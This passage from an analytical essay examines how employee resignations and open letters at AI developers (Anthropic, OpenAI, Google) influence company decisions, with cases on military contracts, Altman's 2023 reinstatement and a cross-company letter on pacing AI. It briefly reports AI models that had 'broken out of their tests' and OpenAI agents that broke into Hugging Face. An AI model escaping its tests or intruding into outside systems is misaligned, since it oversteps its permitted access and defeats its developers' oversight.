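Colleagues also had less to fear in 2026. Leike left the week OpenAI's staff learned about the threat to their equity, whereas Coxon's colleagues had Anthropic's promise that no non-disparagement clause would stop them from raising safety concerns. Anthropic's leaders had been warning about AI for years, so agreeing that the technology was dangerous did not put Hubinger at odds with them. He might have been more cautious if Coxon had accused a named executive of hiding a test result.

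Anthropic's plans to go public may also have given staff more power. Nolan reported that the company had filed confidentially in June and hoped to list as early as mid-October, at a value that could approach $2 trillion. A series of resignations just before the sale would have been expensive. In Gehlbach's terms, the leaders' benefit from letting people leave had fallen, as it had for the East German government. Some commentators immediately asked whether Anthropic would list the risk of extinction in its prospectus, but no one has shown that the planned listing affected what any employee wrote.

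### What critics said about Coxon

*The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who said he was surprised that Coxon could be so definite after six weeks in the job. Coxon said he had been there four months. Another account had him joining in July, which would mean about two. Four months fits best with his statement that he was two months short of the six he needed for his equity to vest.

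Even four months is a short time to judge a company, and Coxon worked on model capabilities rather than safety. Both facts weaken his account of how Anthropic behaves. They weaken his claim about what AI researchers believe much less, because he had been in the industry for three years and people who had been there longer confirmed the claim.

Other critics suspected a publicity campaign. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that discuss AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Paddo replied that this was an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees when to publish it, and that Amodei's essay had been at least as well prepared. Such planning doesn't make a warning false. It would matter more if Hubinger and the others had agreed beforehand to respond, since their posts would have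 been part of the plan, but there is no evidence that they had.

Some people also thought it was all marketing, since a technology that could end the world sounds very powerful. Coxon denied this in his posts, and the fact that he lost his Anthropic equity supports his denial. A marketing motive is harder to rule out for people who still hold shares. Thomas offered to give up his equity for a safer world, but the offer put none of it at risk because nobody could accept it.

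Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, which was then about four years away, while Hubinger's 10% estimate was for the next ten years. Hubinger's estimate therefore does not confirm Coxon's date, though readers could easily have combined the two. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) objected to treating a statement like Coxon's as a forecast. He pointed out that predicting dangerous abilities by 2030 is different from predicting that companies will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard and that humanity will be gone by then, because each step needs its own argument.

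Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that the researcher had not explained what anyone should do about the danger. He had mentioned a temporary ban, but did not say who would impose it or what would end it. This vagueness may have helped him attract support, because people who would have disagreed about a particular law could all agree that they were frightened. The vagueness also left Amodei free to agree with him and propose something milder.

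### When exit amplifies voice and when it drains it

A departure is most likely to encourage dissent when many people who stay already share the leaver's concern but have not said so publicly. It won't make people protest if they disagree with her. A recent shock also helps because it gives everyone a specific event to cite. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February, before the models had broken out of their tests, and far fewer people took up his complaint.

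To strengthen the dissent of those who stay, an employee who leaves has to explain why, preferably with a claim her colleagues can confirm without breaking a confidentiality agreement. They can confirm "we are frightened" much more safely than "the test on 3 June failed". This may be why the largest show of agreement so far was about the general danger of AI. A precise accusation might be more useful to a regulator, but few colleagues could safely support it, and most would not know whether it was true.

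A loud departure is also more likely to strengthen dissent if the person leaving had little influence inside the company. Coxon had been at Anthropic for a few months and did not run a safety team, so the company lost very little internal dissent when he left. When Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, its superalignment team lost both its leaders. Senior people are more credible when they resign, but managers are also most likely to heed their arguments while they stay, so their departures have to provoke a lot more dissent to make up for the loss.

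Repeated exits can weaken the dissent of those who stay if each one removes somebody who would have responded to the next. Had Hubinger, Marks and Benton resigned in support of Coxon, the news would have drawn even more attention for a week, but Anthropic would then have had three fewer critics with access to its models. Pfaff and Kim's upside-down U suggests that departures can strengthen dissent up to a point and then weaken it. Nobody knows how many departures it would take to reach that point at an AI developer, but the number is probably much smaller for a safety team of thirty than for a company of thousands.

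Finally, people must be able to speak up without being punished. OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers about three weeks after Coxon resigned. Whatever the real reason for the dismissals, a colleague who was waiting for two other people to speak up first may now wait for five.

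## When does employee dissent change what an AI company does?

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic led colleagues to speak out, and the company's chief executive mostly agreed with him. But a company can agree with its critics without changing what it does. In chapter 9 of his 1970 book, Hirschman compared the reaction an organisation provokes when it gets worse with the reaction it responds to. If the two differ, people can protest a lot without effect.

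### Protesting in the wrong way

| | Responds mainly to exit | Responds mainly to voice |
|---|---|---|
| **People mostly leave** | A firm with many competitors | The Nigerian railway, or a state school |
| **People mostly complain** | A cable company whose customers can't easily switch | A political body whose members stay and argue |

The problem cases are in the top right and bottom left of the table. *The Problem of Public Schools in a Liberal Democracy* (Labaree, 2021) describes two ways to fix a state school that parents leave instead of criticising. Vouchers would make the school's funding depend on keeping pupils, so it would have to respond to exit. Alternatively, the government could make state schools good enough that unhappy parents would stay and complain.

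If managers ignore complaints but fear departures, worried employees can threaten to leave together or try to get a board or regulator to act on their concerns.

An AI developer is a competitive business, so one would expect it to respond mainly to exit. The best researchers are scarce, and investors value a young company largely for its people, so a run of departures could lower its valuation when it raises money. But a safety researcher's departure may threaten neither the company's top research talent nor its valuation, and a major release is worth more to a company than most testers are.

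A stock market listing could strengthen or weaken the staff's position. Employees who can sell their shares can better afford to resign, which makes their threats to leave more believable. But the new shareholders will mostly want growth. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40% of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, so many people would lose money from a slowdown.

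Managers can also respond to argument, especially when they lose little by giving way. In February 2026 Google left a $100 million drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. Outsiders don't know who argued for leaving or how hard. But if everyone at Google who disliked military work had already resigned, the review might have ended differently.

### The threat to leave OpenAI

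OpenAI's staff made the industry's strongest threat of exit in November 2023, in support of their chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had dismissed him on Friday 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The following Monday, staff signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him.

About 500 people initially signed the letter threatening to quit OpenAI unless its board resigned, and more than 700 had signed by that afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the total at 747 out of 770, or 97%, by the end of the day. The AP could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

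The staff could leave for Microsoft, which they wrote had assured them of jobs for everyone at OpenAI (SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*). They also had powerful allies in investors who were trying to bring Altman back (South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*). Altman returned within five days, with a mostly new board.

According to the signers, the board had said that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. A threat to quit should have had little effect on directors who believed that. But the staff would have continued much the same work at Microsoft, where the directors had no authority, so letting OpenAI collapse might not have made anyone safer.

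Money may have mattered as well. OpenAI's employees had been expecting a tender offer that reportedly valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put it in doubt. Suppose an employee hoped to sell $3 million of equity, and the dismissal cut the chance of a sale from 90% to 40%. Getting Altman back would have been worth $1.5 million to her. If she had instead joined a campaign to delay a model, and the delay lowered the company's value by 10%, success would have cost her $300,000. (The employee and her figures are invented.)

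This suggests that a threat on that scale would be much harder to organise over safety, even if as many people were worried. It doesn't show that people signed for the money. Many admired Altman, and some of the last to sign may have done so only to avoid being among the 23 who didn't.

The outcome may also have made it harder to raise concerns about risk. OpenAI's board was supposed to put the company's mission ahead of profit, so an employee who thought the chief executive was reckless might have complained to the directors. After November 2023, any director who considered acting on such a complaint knew that nearly the whole staff might side with the chief executive.

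### Three disputes over military work

In 2018, Google employees won a dispute with management over the company's work on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage and help choose targets. Thousands signed a petition against the work, and several resigned. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that managers resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract. Google also published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, but removed it from its website in February 2025.

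#### OpenAI changes its contract

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused unless the contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and strike targets without human oversight. Staff at Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic in an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, and asked their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. The letter had more than 200 signers on 27 February (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026), later over 450, almost 400 of them from Google (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*), and eventually nearly 900.

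Altman had said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). But OpenAI agreed its own deal hours after the government labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Some OpenAI researchers criticised the deal publicly. One of them, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote in a post viewed nearly 500,000 times that he did not think the deal was worth it. Customers also seemed to be switching to Anthropic's Claude, which reached the top of Apple's App Store chart for the first time.

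Within days, Altman told staff that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and that OpenAI was amending it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that the new terms ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using location records and other data bought from companies. Agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate change to the contract before they could use OpenAI's models.

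The staff's objections probably contributed to this, but customers and the wider public were protesting at the same time. If OpenAI was mainly worried about losing customers, as an ordinary competitive firm would be, its employees may have helped chiefly by adding to the publicity. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the new terms did not address autonomous weapons. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over both issues, according to Fortune (2026).

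#### Google keeps its deal

On Monday 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject classified military work. Over 20 were directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed a deal for such work at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a source cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The letter probably came too late to affect the decision. Some people had objected earlier, including Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, who said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal.

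Google accepted weaker limits than OpenAI had. Its contract says that the Pentagon should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI kept control of its own, according to The Decoder. The number of signers later reached about a thousand, and Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

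Several things had changed since 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff across the industry, and that Google had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists where people used to organise. Some employees didn't know about the deal. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing.

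The protest was weaker too. Google employs well over 100,000 people, so even a thousand signers made up less than 1% of its staff. They also used voice without jointly threatening to leave, so managers had little reason to fear exit.

### The letter on pacing AI

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, had support from much more senior people at the companies. In it, employees of several AI developers asked the US government to support an international effort to create "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI systems might soon do most AI research themselves, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control.

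The signers wanted to make a slowdown possible in case the world later needed one, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. One signer, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, thought an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban might soon become urgent. Another OpenAI signer, Dean Ball, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for it.

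The number of signers rose from 1,134 on the first day (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) to over 1,200 a day later and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes estimates that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind unit. These estimates use staff counts from LinkedIn profiles, including 10,473 for OpenAI. If OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, as The Information's organisation chart suggested that month, its 350 signers were nearly 8% of staff and the gap with Anthropic was much smaller.

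#### What happened next

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The US government was already involved in decisions about new models. That summer it had restricted some of Anthropic's models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

*The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August on a new federal process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI, though many of its details were confidential. In October a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, got 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report should be due around the beginning of February 2027 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Neither step created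 the international tools that the letter's signers wanted, and it isn't clear that the letter caused either step.

Others in Washington opposed new controls. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote in August that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. He thought it would delay American models while China ignored the rules. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

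### Why one company's staff may not be enough

The signers said they had gone to the government rather than just to their own managers because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell of this invented example, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

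| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. So A races either way, and so does B, and each gets 1 when they could have had 3 if both had slowed.

Now suppose A's staff protest so strongly that it reduces A's payoff from racing by 2. Racing is now worth 2 to A if B slows and −1 if B races, so A slows down. But B still races, because its staff haven't protested. A's payoff falls from 1 to 0 and B's rises from 1 to 4. A's employees have changed what A does, but the less worried company now leads. If B's staff protest just as strongly, both companies slow down and both get 3. Any reduction above 1 would be enough, as long as it applied to both companies.

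Protests across companies can succeed where a protest at one company would only help a rival get ahead. They also show managers who want to slow down that people at other companies want the same. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, said he signed a statement partly because it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate.

But staff would have to put pressure on every important competitor, and xAI was conspicuously absent from the July letter, according to Mowshowitz. Employees in San Francisco also have little influence over Chinese developers, which is one reason the signers wanted an international effort. Even companies that agreed might struggle to make a deal, since competition law can forbid rivals from jointly holding back their products. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI signer, mentioned antitrust as a difficulty. A government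 could make such a deal legal and check that companies kept to it.

Holden Karnofsky's objection that many competitors don't fear a catastrophe applies here too. In the example, such a developer would value a joint slowdown at less than 1, and would not welcome its rivals' staff arranging one.

The dispute over military contracts was an early test of collective voice across companies, and it mostly failed. OpenAI signed a contract while its employees were urging it to stand with Anthropic, and Google signed one two months later. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business but gained customers who approved of its refusal. Refusing a contract that the public dislikes may hurt a company much less than falling behind in the race to build better models.

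### Statements, procedures and decisions

A company can respond to dissent by changing what it says, how it makes decisions or what it does. OpenAI changed what it said when it endorsed the July letter. Some OpenAI staff wanted a new rule that outside lawyers must read every military contract, which would change how the company makes decisions. Google changed what it did when it refused to renew Maven.

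| Case | Demand | Method | Leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Maven, 2018 | Give up the contract | Petition and resignations | Thousands of signers | Changed decision: Google did not renew |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Bring back Altman | Joint threat to leave | 97% of staff, jobs at Microsoft, support from investors | Changed decision: Altman returned |
| OpenAI and the Pentagon, 2026 | Refuse surveillance and autonomous weapons | Letter and public criticism | Customers protested too | Partly changed decision: new limits on surveillance |
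| Google and the Pentagon, 2026 | Refuse classified work | Letter | Few signers and no joint threat to leave | No known change |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Tools to slow AI if necessary | Letter across companies | Senior signers | Changed statements: two companies endorsed it |

Statements are the easiest thing to change, but they still have some value. Google's employees could quote its pledge on weapons for almost seven years, and they could see when the company dropped it. OpenAI's reversal on exit agreements in 2024 went further because it changed the terms on which people could speak, and those terms affect every later dispute.

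Even when dissent changes a decision, the change may not last. Google gave up one military contract in 2018 and accepted a much broader one in 2026. Many organisers of the first protest had presumably left by then. A decision about one contract also leaves managers free to decide differently on the next, and they may announce that decision later or tell fewer people. A change in procedure could last longer if it gave someone the authority to object before the company signed.

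OpenAI kept releasing models after endorsing the July letter, which had not asked it to stop. It launched GPT-6 Astra five weeks later, on 3 September. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the letter's signers, then wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

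### Were managers moving anyway?

Executives often agree with part of what their staff want, which makes it hard to tell who persuaded whom. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the July letter, and that he had already talked to White House officials about the need to slow development. On 4 June, almost eight weeks before the letter came out, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. An Anthropic employee who signed the letter was agreeing with her chief executive, so signing was closer to lobbying the government than to dissenting.

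A security breach prompted the clearest change in a developer's behaviour that summer. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models, deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved, and restricted researchers' access to it. Altman said he had felt the breach "viscerally". Employees had been warning about such dangers for years, but OpenAI paused any of this work only after the break-in.

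The same doubt applies to OpenAI's military contract. Altman said before signing that he shared Anthropic's limits, so he may have welcomed the chance to ask the Pentagon for stricter terms. Public criticism could have helped him get them by showing officials that the original deal was causing him trouble.

Employees could still have influenced these managers earlier without leaving a public record. Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism was based on its own research into how much AI was speeding up AI development, and some of the staff who did that research may have pushed for that call. Executives who have signed a letter alongside a thousand employees may also find it harder to abandon the letter's position when a competitor pulls ahead.

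The best evidence comes from disputes in which staff and managers clearly wanted different things. Google staff won one such dispute in 2018 and lost another in 2026. Both were about who could use the company's AI, and Google lost one contract as a result of the first. No publicly known protest has forced a leading developer to cancel a model that its executives wanted to release. Companies may have held back models after internal objections without the public knowing, since they have little reason to announce it.
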